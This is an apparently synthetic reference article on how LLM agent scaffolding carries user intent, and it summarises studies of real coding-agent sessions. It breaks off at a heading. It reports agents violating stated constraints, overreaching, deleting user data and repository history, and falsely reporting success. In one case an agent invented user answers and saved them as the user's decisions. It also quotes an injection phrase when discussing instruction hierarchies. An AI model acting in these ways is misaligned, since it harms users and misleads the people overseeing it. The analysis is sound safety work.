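# Aligning the Scaffolding of LLM Agents with User Intent: Prompts, Tools, Memory and Control Loops

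## The scaffolding around a language model, and what it means for it to match a user's intent

A large language model (LLM) is a program that takes in text and produces text in reply. By itself it cannot open a file, run a command or recall an earlier conversation. An LLM agent is a language model plus the software that supplies those abilities. The software sends the model a task, reads the reply, carries out the action specified in the reply and returns the result to the model, repeating these steps until the task ends. Coding agents such as OpenAI's Codex, Anthropic's Claude Code and Cursor work this way. A developer describes a change in ordinary English, and the agent searches the code, edits it and runs the tests.

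The software around the model is commonly called "scaffolding" or a "harness", and the two terms mean much the same. In the graduate textbook *Agentic Large Language Models*, van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026) define an agentic LLM as an LLM plus a harness. Rombaut (2026), in *Inside the Scaffold*, writes that a coding agent's scaffolding contains the control loop, tool definitions, state management, and a strategy for filling the model's context. Scaffolding also includes the prompts that the software places before the user's words.

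Researchers call the problem of making an AI system do what people want "alignment". Training the model is one way to work on it, but an agent's alignment also depends on the scaffolding, which determines what the model reads and which of its proposals take effect. For example, good training will not help a model follow a developer's rule that never reaches it.

### The parts of an agent

Guo, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *From Question Answering to Task Completion*, write an agent as a pair, A = ⟨M, H⟩, where M is the model (or several models) and H is the harness. They then divide H into six components:

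- The observation interface turns raw output from the outside world, such as terminal text, file differences and screenshots, into something the model can use.
- The context manager selects what enters the context window, the limited amount of text that the model can take into account at one time.
- The control loop calls the model again and again, and contains the rules for retrying, delegating and stopping.
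- The action interface converts the model's output into operations, for example a shell command or a change to a file.
- The state and artifact store keeps the conversation history, plans, checkpoints and generated files.
- The verification and governance layer checks and restricts what happens, by means of tests, permission prompts, rollback and sandboxes (closed-off environments in which a mistake can do little damage).

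The model can only propose actions. A tool call, which is a structured request to run a command or edit a file, has no effect until the harness validates and executes it, and the harness can also refuse. Guo and colleagues make this point about reliability, but it matters just as much for intent, because a builder can enforce a user's rule before execution, whatever the model has produced.

The scaffolding doesn't need to be large. Valente (2026), in *Understanding the Architecture of Coding Agents*, built a teaching agent called Ark in 1,471 lines of Python. The control loop takes 18 of those lines, and the system prompt, the standing instructions that the scaffolding sends before the user's message, takes 33. Production systems are bigger and vary considerably. Rombaut read the source code of 13 open-source coding agents and found that they had between zero tools (in Aider, where the user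 does the navigating) and 37, and used seven strategies for shortening a conversation that has grown too long. Still, seven of the 13 rely mainly on the same simple loop, ReAct, in which the model alternates between reasoning and acting.

Scaffolding can change a model's task considerably, even when the model itself stays the same. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (Zhou, Chai and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that has to implement a feature in a large repository, run the tests and open a pull request (a proposal to merge the change). Without supporting structure, the model has to keep track of the repository's layout, the project's conventions and the state of the work in one fragile prompt. With that structure, stored project memory supplies the background, written procedures supply the conventions, and the harness sequences the steps and checks the outputs.

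### A request to add pagination

Take a developer who maintains the back office of an online shop. The orders page lists every order the shop has ever received, and it has become slow. She types:

"Add pagination to the orders page. Don't change the database schema. Show me a plan before you edit anything."

Pagination means splitting a long list into pages. The schema defines the database's tables, their columns and the links between them. Although the shop is invented, this kind of work is ordinary. Valente's benchmark for Ark uses a small e-commerce application, and one of its ten tasks is to fix a pagination error in the product catalogue.

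Her three sentences give the agent different kinds of instruction. "Add pagination" states a goal. "Don't change the database schema" is a side constraint, a rule about how the agent may do the task, and it still applies in later turns. The sentence about the plan sets the order of work. She doesn't say how many orders go on a page, whether the newest come first, or whether a search filter stays on when someone clicks through to page two. Her request is underspecified on any of these points where she would care about the answer.

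### Once through the loop

Sun, Han and colleagues (2026), who built the *Agents' Last Exam* benchmark of professional tasks, describe a loop that Claude Code, Codex and the open-source OpenClaw share. It builds the context, calls the model, determines the action, executes the tool and handles overflow. Here is that loop with the developer's request in it.

The scaffolding first builds the context. A model retains nothing between calls, so the scaffolding must send everything relevant each time. Ark sends the system prompt, the user's task, the project instruction file (AGENTS.md) if the repository has one, a short summary of the files read and searches made so far, and the most recent steps in full. A project instruction file holds standing guidance for one code base, such as its conventions and test commands.

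Next the scaffolding calls the model, which replies with text. Suppose the reply is a tool call to search the code for the word "orders". The scaffolding checks that the call is well formed and that its rules permit the call. If a reply is malformed, Ark gives the model one chance to repair it. If that fails, Ark ends the run with an error.

The scaffolding then runs the call, here a text search over the files, and adds the matching lines to the history. The model receives them on the next pass and may then call a tool to read the file that draws the orders page.

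Before that pass, the scaffolding has to check that the history, which grows with every step, still fits in the context window. Many agents use compaction, which replaces a long history with a shorter version, usually a summary. The summary still records that the model has read a certain file, but no longer includes the file's contents. Ark simply resends only the four latest steps. It also resends the user's task every time, so the task isn't lost, but a rule that appeared only in the history would disappear after four more steps.

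Finally, the loop continues or stops. Under the usual rule, described in OpenAI's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, it repeats until the model writes a message to the user instead of making another tool call. That message may be an answer or a question, but in the developer's case it should be a plan. Control then returns to her, and when she replies, the scaffolding includes the earlier messages and tool calls in the prompt for the new turn.

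The pieces of her request therefore depend on different parts of the scaffolding.

| Piece of the request | What carries it | What that part has to do |
|---|---|---|
| "Add pagination to the orders page" | Her message in the context; the tools for searching, reading and editing | Deliver her words whole, and let the model find and change the right files |
| "Don't change the database schema" | The context at every step; the memory after compaction; the permissions on tools | Keep the rule in view to the end, and block migrations (scripts that alter the schema) |
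| "Show me a plan before you edit anything" | The control loop and its approval step | Withhold the editing tools until she accepts a plan |
| Page size, sort order, filters (unsaid) | The project instruction file, the existing code, or a question to her | Supply the answer, or find out that nobody has given one |
| An account of what happened (unsaid) | The closing message, the file differences and the test results | Let her compare what the agent reports with what it did |

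Scaffolding can implement a rule as text or as code. In Rombaut's example of this distinction, a project file that says "always run tests before committing" is configuration, while the loop that runs the tests and feeds back the failures is architecture. The difference matters for the developer's plan. If the scaffolding only includes her sentence in the prompt, the model will probably follow it. If the scaffolding also removes the editing tools until she approves, the model cannot edit early. Ark handles consent the second way, by displaying the finished patch with the command that would apply it and waiting for the user's approval.

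### Instructions, intentions and what lies beyond them

Philosophers and alignment researchers distinguish several meanings of "what the developer wants". *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) lists six things an artificial agent might align with. *Towards Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (Shen, Knearem and colleagues, 2024) reviews more than 400 papers, finds that researchers use words such as "intentions", "preferences" and "values" interchangeably, and adopts Gabriel's scheme. The middle column below follows Gabriel's definitions, and the right-hand column applies them to the orders page.

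| Goal | The agent does what... | On the orders page, it... |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | the user tells it to do | splits the list into pages, leaves the schema alone and shows a plan first |
| Expressed intentions | the user means by that | makes the page fast again without upsetting anyone who relies on the database |
| Revealed preferences | the user's behaviour suggests she prefers | shows 25 orders per page, because she chose 25 elsewhere |
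| Informed preferences | the user would want if she were rational and informed | alters the schema after all, on the theory that she would agree if she knew more |
| Interests | is objectively good for the user | refuses to start at two in the morning, because she needs sleep |
| Values | it morally ought to do, as the individual or society defines it | hides customers' addresses from staff who have no need of them |

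An instruction is what the user explicitly said, and an intention is what she meant by it. To warn against confusing the two, Gabriel cites King Midas, who asked that everything he touched turn to gold and got exactly that. He also cites an artificial agent trained to maximise its score in the boat-racing game CoastRunners. The agent circled endlessly, collecting points without finishing the race. To close what Gabriel calls the "instruction-intention gap", a system may need a fairly complete grasp of language and of the institutions and practices that give words their implied meaning.

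In software, the gap between instruction and intent often depends on the meaning of a single technical word. Suppose the developer forbade schema changes because another team's reports read the same tables, but she did not think to mention the reason. The simplest way to speed up the page may be to add an index, an extra structure that helps the database find rows quickly. Many database tools treat an index as part of the schema, but a developer worried about broken reports may be thinking only of tables and columns. Her instruction therefore arguably forbids the index, even though adding it is probably consistent with her intent. The mismatch can also be trivial. If the agent saves its plan as a new text file in the repository, it has technically edited something before she approved, but she is unlikely to mind.

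Scaffolding can reasonably be held responsible for these two levels, instructions and intentions, because evidence of both is available to it. A builder can store the text of the instruction and compare it with what the model received. The intention is harder to establish, but the user knows a good deal about it, and the agent can ask her.

The other levels offer no such check. Revealed preferences are inferred from behaviour, but Gabriel notes that at any moment many different goals would make the same observed behaviour optimal, a problem Ng and Russell called degeneracy. A developer who clicks "approve" forty times in a row may trust the agent, or she may have stopped reading. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) adds that preferences may be underspecified, misinformed, harmful or adaptive, meaning that people come to want only what they have learned to expect. Informed preferences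 and interests require someone other than the user to judge what they are. Values raise the question of whose values to use, and *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024) objects that Gabriel's own definition of them is too vague to operationalise. It proposes defining values more tightly, as criteria that people use in choosing and that are not merely means to something else. This definition helps in designing a survey or a training target but is of little use in a permission check.

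Preferences are still useful. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) argues that people construct their preferences from values, norms and reasons, so preferences are informative about those things but are not the proper target. Scaffolding can likewise treat a remembered preference as evidence of intent. The developer's habit of choosing 25 rows is decent evidence that she wants 25 here, but the scaffolding should switch to 50 as soon as she asks for it.

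Gabriel gives good reasons for not stopping at intentions, which may be irrational, misinformed or harmful. Scaffolding that served every user's intentions would also help a fraudster. He favours principles that combine some direction by the user with limits that do not depend on her, and Shen and colleagues likewise settle on values as the goal. *The Challenge of Value Alignment* (2021) calls alignment with instructions and intentions a possible stepping stone towards that larger aim, which seems right. A match with intent is worth having and measuring, but it does not show that the task was a good one to do. For that, people have to rely on the model's training, its provider's policies, and the law.

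### A working definition

The following definition is this reference's own synthesis, not an industry standard. An agent's scaffolding matches a user's intent on a task when five conditions hold, each with a test.

1. *Delivery: the request reaches the model intact.* Record the exact text that the scaffolding sends to the model and compare it with what the user wrote. A message can lose its last paragraph to a length limit. It can also lose a qualification when one model hands a part of the task to another in its own words.

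2. *Duration: the request stays in force as long as the user meant it to.* Look at the context again late in the task, and after every compaction. The ban on schema changes should still be there, or a block in the code should be enforcing it. A rule that the user has withdrawn should no longer have any effect.

3. *Ability: the agent can do what the user asks.* Give a competent person only the agent's tools and see whether they could finish the job. Ark fails here on the orders request. Its model may list files, read them, search them, run the tests or finish, and to finish it must hand over a patch. No action exists by which it could put a plan in front of the developer.

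4. *Restraint: the agent does not go beyond what it has authority to do.* Compare the log of actions with what the user, or someone entitled to set limits for her, has allowed. Anything outside is overreach, even when it turns out to be useful. If the agent adds pagination and also tidies up the customer page, it fails.

5. *Truthful report: the agent tells the user truthfully what it did.* Compare the closing message with the file differences and the test results, and check what the message leaves out.

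The last of these needs its own condition because of how the loop ends. As OpenAI points out, a coding agent's primary output is often the changed code on the user's machine, yet every turn ends with a message such as "I added the architecture.md you asked for". A busy user may read only the message. Ark's results show how a message could be accurate and still mislead. Asked to rename a function and update every use of it, Ark changed the definition and the visible test but missed some of the other places that used the old name. The visible tests passed, but a hidden test failed because one module could no longer load. In another task, Ark handled the invalid orders that the visible tests covered but produced the wrong kind of error for a customer record without an id. "All tests pass" would have been true both times. Valente ran each of the ten tasks only once, with one model, so these two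 examples show a kind of failure but not how often it occurs.

Someone can check delivery and ability largely by reading the scaffolding's code and logs, while checking duration takes a long session. Restraint and truthful reporting also depend on the model, which may ignore a rule it received in full or describe its work wrongly. The scaffolding can help by refusing the forbidden action and attaching the actual file differences to the message. Quality is not one of the five conditions because an agent could meet them all and still write a clumsy orders page through lack of skill. The model seems to matter more than the harness for skill, since Sun and colleagues attribute roughly three times as much of the spread in performance to the choice of model as to the choice of harness.

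### When the user changes her mind

The developer accepts the plan. Halfway through, the agent reports that the new page is still slow, and she writes, "Fine, add an index if you need one."

She has probably made one exception to her rule about the schema, for the index, and still doesn't want columns added or changed. If the agent now restructures the orders table, it has failed on restraint. It has failed on duration if it still refuses to add the index because a summary of the conversation kept the original ban but dropped the exception. This second error is easy to overlook because an agent that follows an outdated rule looks careful.

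OpenAI describes how the conversation history goes into the prompt for each new turn, so the prompt will contain both "don't change the schema" and "add an index if you need one". The model still has to work out from their order and wording that the later message narrows the earlier one. Scaffolding can make this easier by keeping the user's current rules in a separate list and updating it with each new message from her.

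Shen and colleagues criticise alignment research for treating its target as static when people's goals shift as they use AI. Their argument concerns long-term changes in people and societies, so it applies to a coding session only by analogy. The philosopher Michael Bratman's account of intention, which Gabriel cites in a footnote, fits more closely. Bratman holds that intentions are elements of larger plans, which are typically partial, with details that people fill in later. On this view, the developer may not have changed her mind, and the slow page may have prompted her to fill a gap in her plan. The scaffolding can treat the two cases in much the same way. Work the agent did under the earlier instruction was authorised at the time, and her newest message governs what comes next.

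The definition is imprecise at one point, because "as long as the user meant it to" assumes that she meant something definite. She may never have thought about whether her demand for a plan covered only the original work or whether adding an index would call for a second plan. A tester can't settle this from the log and would have to ask her or have several people judge what a reasonable developer would expect. She wanted the original plan so that she could see the design before any code changed, which suggests a short second plan.

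### When the words defeat the purpose

Now suppose the agent follows the request to the letter. It shows a plan, receives approval and leaves the schema alone. Its code displays 25 orders at a time, with page numbers at the bottom of the screen, but it still fetches every order from the database, so the page takes as long to load as before.

The agent followed every word of the instruction but produced nothing the developer can use. "The request" and "what the user asks" should be read to include the intention behind the words, because otherwise the definition gives the wrong result here. She asked for pagination because the page was slow. Even if she didn't mention that, the scaffolding could have helped, for instance with a tool that measures the page's load time or a planning step in which the model states the purpose it has assumed. If the model had written in its plan that this change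 would shorten the list on screen but not speed up the page, she could have objected before the agent wrote any code.

A harder case arises when the user's purpose requires something her words forbid. Suppose that only an index will make the page fast, and she has not yet allowed one. Under the condition of restraint, the agent should not add it, though someone who takes Midas to heart might do so to serve her purpose. An inferred intention may fill a gap in a request or rule out a reading that would be useless to her, but it should not give the agent permissions she withheld. The agent should report the conflict and wait.

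This asymmetry exists because the agent does not know why she made the rule. If she was thinking of the other team's reports, an index would do no harm. If she was thinking of the shop's busiest week, it might, because in some databases building an index on a large table can block new orders from being written until it finishes. She can grant permission in one short message, and a stalled shop would be much worse for her than having to send it. The drawback of the asymmetry is that the agent will interrupt her more often, sometimes for permission she would have given without a thought.

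### Whose wishes the scaffolding carries

The context window can reflect the wishes of people other than the user. The maker of the scaffolding writes the system prompt, the tools and the loop. The deploying organisation, here the company that runs the shop, installs the agent, sets its permissions and often writes the project instruction file. The user types the request. A programmer who builds an agent and runs it on a private project fills all three roles, but in a company they are usually filled by different people.

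Research on alignment has not always distinguished the user's intent from the creator's. *The Challenge of Value Alignment* observes that the field has tended to assume a single human operator. Shen and colleagues quote a definition under which an AI system should produce the outcomes intended by its "creator and/or user", but this definition does not address cases where the two want different things.

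The interests of the maker and the user often differ over money. The scaffolding resends the system prompt with every call, so each line in it adds cost and delay. Ark resends only four recent steps for the same reason. The developer using the agent, who may not see that bill, would rather it still had the file it read six steps ago. A maker who tunes a product by its ratings is also tempted to favor pleasing reports over complete ones. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* notes that existing systems rely heavily on what users' choices and clicks suggest they want, and a cheerful "Done!" could well earn more approval than a list of things the agent did not test.

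The organisation's instructions can conflict with the user's over the task itself. Suppose the company's instruction file says that every list must use the shared pagination component, which needs an extra column in the table, but the developer has ruled out schema changes. Both instructions are legitimate and both reach the model, so the scaffolding must determine which takes precedence. If the company's rule does, the agent does not fail the developer merely by obeying it, but it does fail her if it adds the column without telling her, or if it drops her request without telling her whose rule prevented it. She may have no other way to find out because, as Valente notes, commercial systems such as Claude Code and Cursor do not disclose their implementations.

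The agent's work can also affect people outside the conversation, such as the customers whose orders appear on the page and the team whose reports use the same tables. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* asks whether developers should consider only the user or also the goals and well-being of others. The five conditions answer this only in part, because they protect outsiders only as far as the user, the organisation or the law has limited what the agent may do. For instance, the request never mentions the reporting team, although their reports are the reason for the instruction "don't change the database schema". If a summary drops that instruction halfway through the task and the agent's permissions allow the migration, nothing else in the scaffolding protects those reports.

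## How misalignment appears in real coding sessions

The orders page is an invented example, but thousands of real sessions are public because some developers keep logs of their conversations with coding agents in open repositories. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) analysed 20,574 of these sessions from 1,639 repositories in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*. Most were chat histories exported with SpecStory, and the other 5,785 came from an early version of the dataset described in *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026). Developers worked in a code editor such as Cursor in 12,231 sessions, and on the command line with agents such as Claude Code in the other 8,343.

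### How the researchers found the episodes

Tang and colleagues count misalignment only when the developer corrects the agent or objects to what it did. The study therefore does not record cases where a developer quietly repairs the agent's code or discards it without comment. They consider only instructions and intentions, since chat logs give too little evidence about a person's preferences, interests or values.

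The language model GPT-5.4 read each session as a whole, because an objection in the eighth message may make sense only alongside an instruction in the third. It recorded each breakdown with quotations as evidence, producing 29,896 records, many of them wrong. In some, the model had applied its own standard of good conduct and marked as a failure something that never bothered the developer. In others, it had marked work as skipped that the agent may have done outside the visible chat. In a second pass, the model compared each record with the quotations in it and kept 16,118 episodes, or 54%.

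Two researchers then examined 200 of the surviving records and accepted 93% as genuine. They also rated 30 sessions for completeness. The average score was 1.77 out of 2, so the method seems to miss few of the breakdowns that a reader could find in the log.

Finally, GPT-5.4 labelled each episode by form, cause, damage and resolution. On 100 episodes that the researchers had labelled by hand, its accuracy was 0.84 for the form, 0.72 for the cause and 0.64 for the severity of the damage. The two researchers themselves agreed on the cause in only 65% of cases and on the severity in 71%. The figures for forms are therefore more reliable than those for causes and severity.

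### Seven forms

About 30% of the episodes have more than one form, so the shares in this table overlap and must not be added.

| Form | What the agent does | All episodes | Editor | Command line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constraint violation | Breaks a rule that the developer stated | 38.33% | 32.26% | 49.49% |
| Misread intent | Acts on a wrong interpretation of the request | 26.95% | 28.39% | 24.31% |
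| Inaccurate self-reporting | Misstates the status of its own work | 22.58% | 20.36% | 26.66% |
| Faulty implementation | Attempts the right task but writes incorrect code | 17.82% | 22.89% | 8.49% |
| Wrong diagnosis | Misunderstands the code or the technical problem | 11.56% | 12.78% | 9.30% |
| Overreach | Does more than the developer asked | 10.20% | 11.50% | 7.80% |
| Execution error | Issues a malformed or misdirected command | 2.87% | 2.09% | 4.32% |

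Many constraint violations are small. Agents kept asking for confirmation after developers had told them to stop, or marked tasks as done without the approval the developer had required. In one case, an agent turned a minimal database change, letting a single column hold empty values, into a full migration workflow. In the worst published example, a developer wanted help with passwordless login, and the agent changed the cloud configuration in a way that replaced the pool of user accounts and destroyed the existing users' data. The record describes the constraint as one the agent should have inferred, although the codebook reserves the constraint violation label for rules the developer stated. Breaking a rule and misreading an intention are evidently harder to tell apart than reporting them as two separate percentages suggests.

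The judge attributed 44.10% of misread-intent episodes to an underspecified instruction. When one developer asked "could we paginate?", the agent added infinite scroll, which loads more items as the reader moves down the page, and the developer had to ask how to get to the next page. The same could happen to the developer of the orders page, who also asked for pagination without describing the controls.

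In most cases of inaccurate self-reporting, the agent announces success too early. One agent, asked to verify a task item by item, replied that all ten parts were complete and the feature worked. The developer tried the feature and got an error because the database lacked a column it needed. Of these episodes, 27.56% also involve a constraint violation, such as when an agent reports that it has met a condition but the conversation shows that it hasn't.

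Faulty implementation is ordinary bad code. One developer asked for more thorough tests of a function that interprets years. The agent misunderstood the function and added a test that failed because it expected 1961 where the function returned 1936. Wrong diagnosis happens earlier, before the agent has written anything. When one developer pasted build errors that named specific source files, the agent replied that those files did not exist in the project and suggested that the hosting service was using old settings. A fresh build gave the same errors in the same files. The judge most often attributed wrong diagnoses to premature action, in which the agent settles on a plausible explanation before looking at enough of the project.

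The 11.56% figure may understate how common wrong diagnoses are. *Failure as a Process* (2026), which examines 1,794 runs by command-line agents on 89 tasks, finds that most failures are epistemic, meaning they concern what the agent knows or assumes. They tend to start early and stay hidden until the agent can no longer recover. A developer may therefore complain about broken code when the original error was a false belief many steps earlier. A judge that relies on her complaint could then record a faulty implementation and miss the wrong diagnosis behind it.

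In the example of overreach, a developer asked why a slide was showing in landscape format. Instead of explaining, the agent changed the proportions of the whole presentation, and the developer replied that it should all be in landscape. Tang and colleagues' category of "overreach" is narrower than a breach of the condition of restraint, because they count actions the developer had expressly forbidden as constraint violations. Their 10.20% figure for overreach therefore excludes some of the most serious cases of agents exceeding their authority.

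Execution errors are the rarest form of misalignment and perhaps the easiest to repair. One agent joined two commands with "&&", which the developer's version of PowerShell immediately rejected with an error. Among execution errors with a visible resolution, agents corrected 20.21% without the developer objecting, compared with 2.99% for all forms of misalignment.

### What the causes and costs can support

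The most common cause is "instruction-following failure", at 36.49% of episodes. The judge applied this label when an agent disobeyed a clear instruction and the conversation offered no more specific explanation, such as ambiguity or forgotten context. The second most common is "cannot determine", at 26.85%. The codebook does not allow both labels on the same episode, so together they cover 63% of episodes, and for these the study identifies what went wrong but explains little about why.

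The less common causes are more informative: underspecified instructions (15.36%), premature action (11.11%), scope expansion (9.47%), loss of earlier context (4.30%) and default habits overriding the developer's stated preference (2.44%). In one example of the last, an agent refused to use an available model because its knowledge of models was out of date.

In 90.50% of episodes, the developer lost effort and trust but the agent did no damage to the system. Another 8.44% involved damage that was easy to reverse, usually to the code being worked on. Only 11 episodes, 0.07%, left damage that was hard to undo. For instance, agents finalised a release without confirmation, or rewrote a repository's history and deleted uncommitted work. The count of 11 is uncertain because severity is the judge's least reliable label. Tang and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.8 to repeat the analysis on 500 sessions,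 and hard-to-reverse damage stayed below 2% of episodes under both models. This suggests that such damage is rare, but 2% of the full set would still be more than 300 episodes.

Only 9.33% of episodes show a resolution in the conversation. In 91.49% of those, the agent fixed the problem after the developer objected, and in 5.52% the developer took over. Resolving a fault that had reached the developer therefore usually required the developer to step in. These figures don't measure how often agents catch their own errors, because the study identifies breakdowns through developers' objections and usually misses mistakes that an agent repairs before anyone complains.

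### Editor sessions, command-line sessions and the trend

Misalignment episodes were less frequent in command-line sessions (0.051 per user message) than in editor sessions (0.132). The command-line episodes also differed in kind, with nearly half involving a constraint violation. When they damaged the system, the damage more often spread beyond the code being worked on. It reached other project files or the repository's history in 31.03% of cases (12.70% in editors) and outside systems such as live deployments in 7.82% (1.60% in editors). This is unsurprising because command-line agents often handle deployment and version control.

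The interface alone cannot explain these gaps, because developers in the two settings use different agents for different work. Tang and colleagues repeated the comparison within the SpecStory sessions and found differences in the same direction, but the gap in faulty implementation narrowed as the command-line share rose from 8.49% to 11.65%.

Misalignment also recurs within a project. After a session with at least one episode, the chance of another in the repository's next session was 51.9%, compared with 33.6% after a session with none. Execution errors were especially persistent. When two neighbouring sessions both had misalignment, an execution error in the second was about four times as likely as usual if the first had one. One possible explanation is that a project's environment stays the same between sessions. If a project uses PowerShell, for example, the model can repeat its mistake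 unless the scaffolding supplies that fact. But some projects may also be harder than others, and the figures can't distinguish the two explanations.

Between February 2025 and April 2026, the number of misalignment episodes per user message fell. Constraint violations and inaccurate self-reporting each made up a growing share of episodes over that period, while the shares of wrong diagnosis, overreach and faulty implementation shrank. A type of episode can become less frequent even as its share grows. For example, if the overall rate halves while constraint violations rise from 30% to 40% of episodes, a developer sees a third fewer violations per message.

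The evidence is also stronger for the increase in constraint violations than for the increase in inaccurate self-reporting. The share of constraint violations rose significantly in both editor and command-line sessions. Inaccurate self-reporting trended upwards in both, but neither trend was statistically significant. Part of its overall rise may therefore come from the growing number of command-line sessions, where false reports are more common. That growth may also explain part of the fall in the rate per message, which is lower in command-line sessions.

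*Between the Commits* (2026), a study of one codebase written entirely by AI, provides further evidence of improvement. Messages correcting the agent's alignment were much rarer there than in an earlier collection of editor chats, and the study suggests that agents may have become better at following instructions. This evidence is weak because one side of the comparison is a single command-line project.

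### How often users push back, and how much code they keep

Baumann and colleagues studied the same kind of sessions but did not assess whether anything had gone wrong. As of September 2026, their dataset has grown to almost 18,000 sessions from more than 700 repositories. In the Claude Code sessions, users interrupted the agent in 4.5% of turns and pushed back in 45.7%, a total of 50.2%. The agent stopped to ask for clarification in about 3% of turns.

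Baumann and colleagues found pushback in nearly half of all turns, while Tang and colleagues found 0.051 episodes per message on the command line. The two studies count different things, and neither figure measures how often agents depart from what users want. Baumann and colleagues include corrections that merely supply missing information or redirect the approach, much of which is normal steering. Tang and colleagues counted only breakdowns that materially impeded progress, discarded those with thin evidence, and could count several objections as one episode. The labels are also imperfect. The small model used to classify pushback matched human experts on 79 of 100 messages when the task was only to identify whether a message was pushback.

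Sessions with frequent pushback can also end well. A language model rated 87.5% of the sessions at 50 or more out of 100 for success, and the most common type of user kept a stable goal while making precise corrections.

The tool call that Claude Code uses to leave its planning mode makes up 0.1% of all tool calls, yet it was the last one before 14.7% of interruptions. Users often stepped in just as Claude Code was about to act on a plan. Part of this may be an effect of the design, since users are likely to reply when they are shown a plan. Even so, it suggests that a request such as "show me a plan before you edit anything" is useful in practice.

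Of the code that agents wrote, 59.4% survived into a commit. The largest share of the rest was code that users deleted before committing. Survival was higher, at 65.0%, in "vibe coding" sessions, where the agent wrote more than 99% of the committed lines. Baumann and colleagues point out that those users may have received better code or may have checked it less.

The change over time calls for the same caution. In the first release of *SWE-chat*, from April 2026, 44% of agent-written code survived and users pushed back or interrupted in 44% of turns. Both figures have since risen. The higher survival rate suggests that agents improved, even though users pushed back more often. But between the releases the number of repositories more than tripled and the share of Claude Code sessions fell from 85% to 68.8%, so the difference may come from who was contributing. The dataset also omits sessions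 in which the user abandoned all of the agent's output, because the logging tool saves a session only when there is a commit. Success and survival rates are therefore probably lower in practice than in the dataset.

### From the form to the part of the scaffolding

A builder who finds one of the seven forms of misalignment can seldom tell from the logs which part of the scaffolding to repair. Logs contain what the user typed and what the agent replied, but usually not the exact text that the scaffolding sent to the model. When an agent breaks a rule from an hour earlier, the model may have ignored a rule that was still in its context, or a summary may have dropped the rule before the model's last call. The two cases can look identical in the conversation, and the judge might call either one an instruction-following failure.

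Sometimes the scaffolding and the model are both at fault. In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (2026), Transluce, an AI research organisation, looked for agents that oversell their work and found severe cases in 1.8% of SWE-chat sessions. In one of these, the agent was supposed to interview the user and record the answers in a file for other agents to rely on. The question tool was broken and returned sixteen messages saying that the user had answered, with no answer in them. The agent invented a choice each time, then saved the results as the user's decisions. The user, who had seen no questions, asked where the answers had come from. This might have been prevented if the tool had returned an error or the model had mentioned the blank replies.

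Separating the effects of the model from those of the scaffolding requires an experiment that varies each independently. *Pairing Matters* (2026), for example, sorts 1,100 failed runs by model, harness and the combination of the two. Tang and colleagues could not do the same because SpecStory does not record the model used, and nearly 95% of the annotated responses in their SWE-chat sessions came from Claude models.

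The following table therefore lists hypotheses. The forms of misalignment come from Tang and colleagues, but the links to parts of the scaffolding are this reference's inferences from how those parts work. In any given episode, the model alone may be the cause.

| Form in the log | Scaffolding faults that could produce it | What to check first |
|---|---|---|
| Constraint violation | Compaction or a length limit removed the rule; a project instruction file contradicts it; no permission check enforces it | Whether the rule was in the text sent to the model just before the violation |
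| Misread intent | The agent has no way to ask a question or show a plan; the project's conventions never reach the model; one model reworded the request for another | Whether the missing detail was available anywhere, and whether the agent could have asked for it |
| Inaccurate self-reporting | A tool hides errors or returns an empty success message; the control loop lets the agent finish without running any checks; the system prompt asks for brief, positive summaries | The closing message against the raw tool output and the file differences |
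| Faulty implementation | The agent cannot run the code or the tests; the scaffolding cuts test failures short before returning them; the reading tool shows only part of a file | Whether the agent ran its code, and what the model received afterwards |
| Wrong diagnosis | Search results are incomplete; the context holds an outdated copy or summary of a file; the control loop allows edits before any investigation | Whether the decisive log line or file was in the context, complete and current |
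| Overreach | Editing tools stay available when the user has only asked a question; permissions are wider than the task; the system prompt encourages initiative | Which permission allowed the extra action, and whether the task needed it |
| Execution error | The context omits the operating system, shell or working directory; a tool's description is unclear; error messages do not return to the model | Whether the failed command matches the environment described in the context |

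The percentages are a poor guide to which row to address first. Developers tend to complain when an agent breaks a rule, but they may fix a small bug without mentioning it, so Tang and colleagues expect their method to undercount such bugs. A team that fixes only what its users complain about will miss them too. Comparing the agent's edits with the code that users commit, as Baumann and colleagues do, can reveal some of these silent corrections, but not the reasons for them. A user may have deleted forty lines because they were wrong or because she changed her mind about the feature.

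## Writing system prompts and project instruction files

The scaffolding assembles an agent's instructions from several sources into one long text for the model. This text includes the system prompt, the project instruction file, the user's message and a description of each tool. The tool descriptions also act as instructions, because their wording affects when the model calls each tool. The scaffolding may also insert reminders while the agent works, such as an error message that repeats a rule the agent has skipped.

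The user's own message can be a small part of the text an agent receives. The developer's request about the orders page is 19 words long. In *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents* (2026), a census of instruction files, the median project has 818 words of standing instructions, and one project in ten has more than 3,010. Some projects spread them over several files. In *On the Impact of AGENTS.md Files* (Lulla, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), only 89 of the 132 repositories collected had a single AGENTS.md in the top folder.

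In *AI Agents Do Not Fail Alone*, Bousetouane (2026) calls the process that joins these sources "context assembly". It determines what enters the context, in what order and with what priority, and how far the model should trust each piece.

### Which instruction should prevail

One common approach is an instruction hierarchy, which Bousetouane lists among the techniques for protecting agents from hostile text. Typically, the system prompt ranks above the user's message, and the agent treats text retrieved by a tool as information, not instructions. This works well against a web page that contains "ignore your previous instructions", but less well when a company and its employee want different things, because a text's position in the context doesn't show who wrote it or what they are entitled to decide.

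In an experiment for *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, Khatri (2026) added each project's AGENTS.md to the system prompt in Claude Code, but put it at the start of the user's message in Codex, which had no option for extending the system prompt. If position alone determined which instructions take precedence, a company rule in AGENTS.md would override the user in Claude Code but not in Codex.

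The order below is this reference's own recommendation. It goes by authority instead of position.

1. The limits that the model's provider and the agent's maker set, for instance on harmful uses, apply to everyone.
2. The organisation's restrictions apply unless it allows users to lift them.
3. Within those limits, the user's explicit instructions outrank the project's general conventions, and her later instructions outrank her earlier ones.
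4. The project's conventions settle what she left open.
5. Text that the agent comes across in web pages, tickets or code comments has no authority of its own.

Under this order, prohibitions are cumulative. If the company forbids changes to the customer table and the developer forbids changes to the schema, the agent has to respect both. If it can't finish the task without breaking a rule, it should stop and report which one.

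### A conflict over migrations

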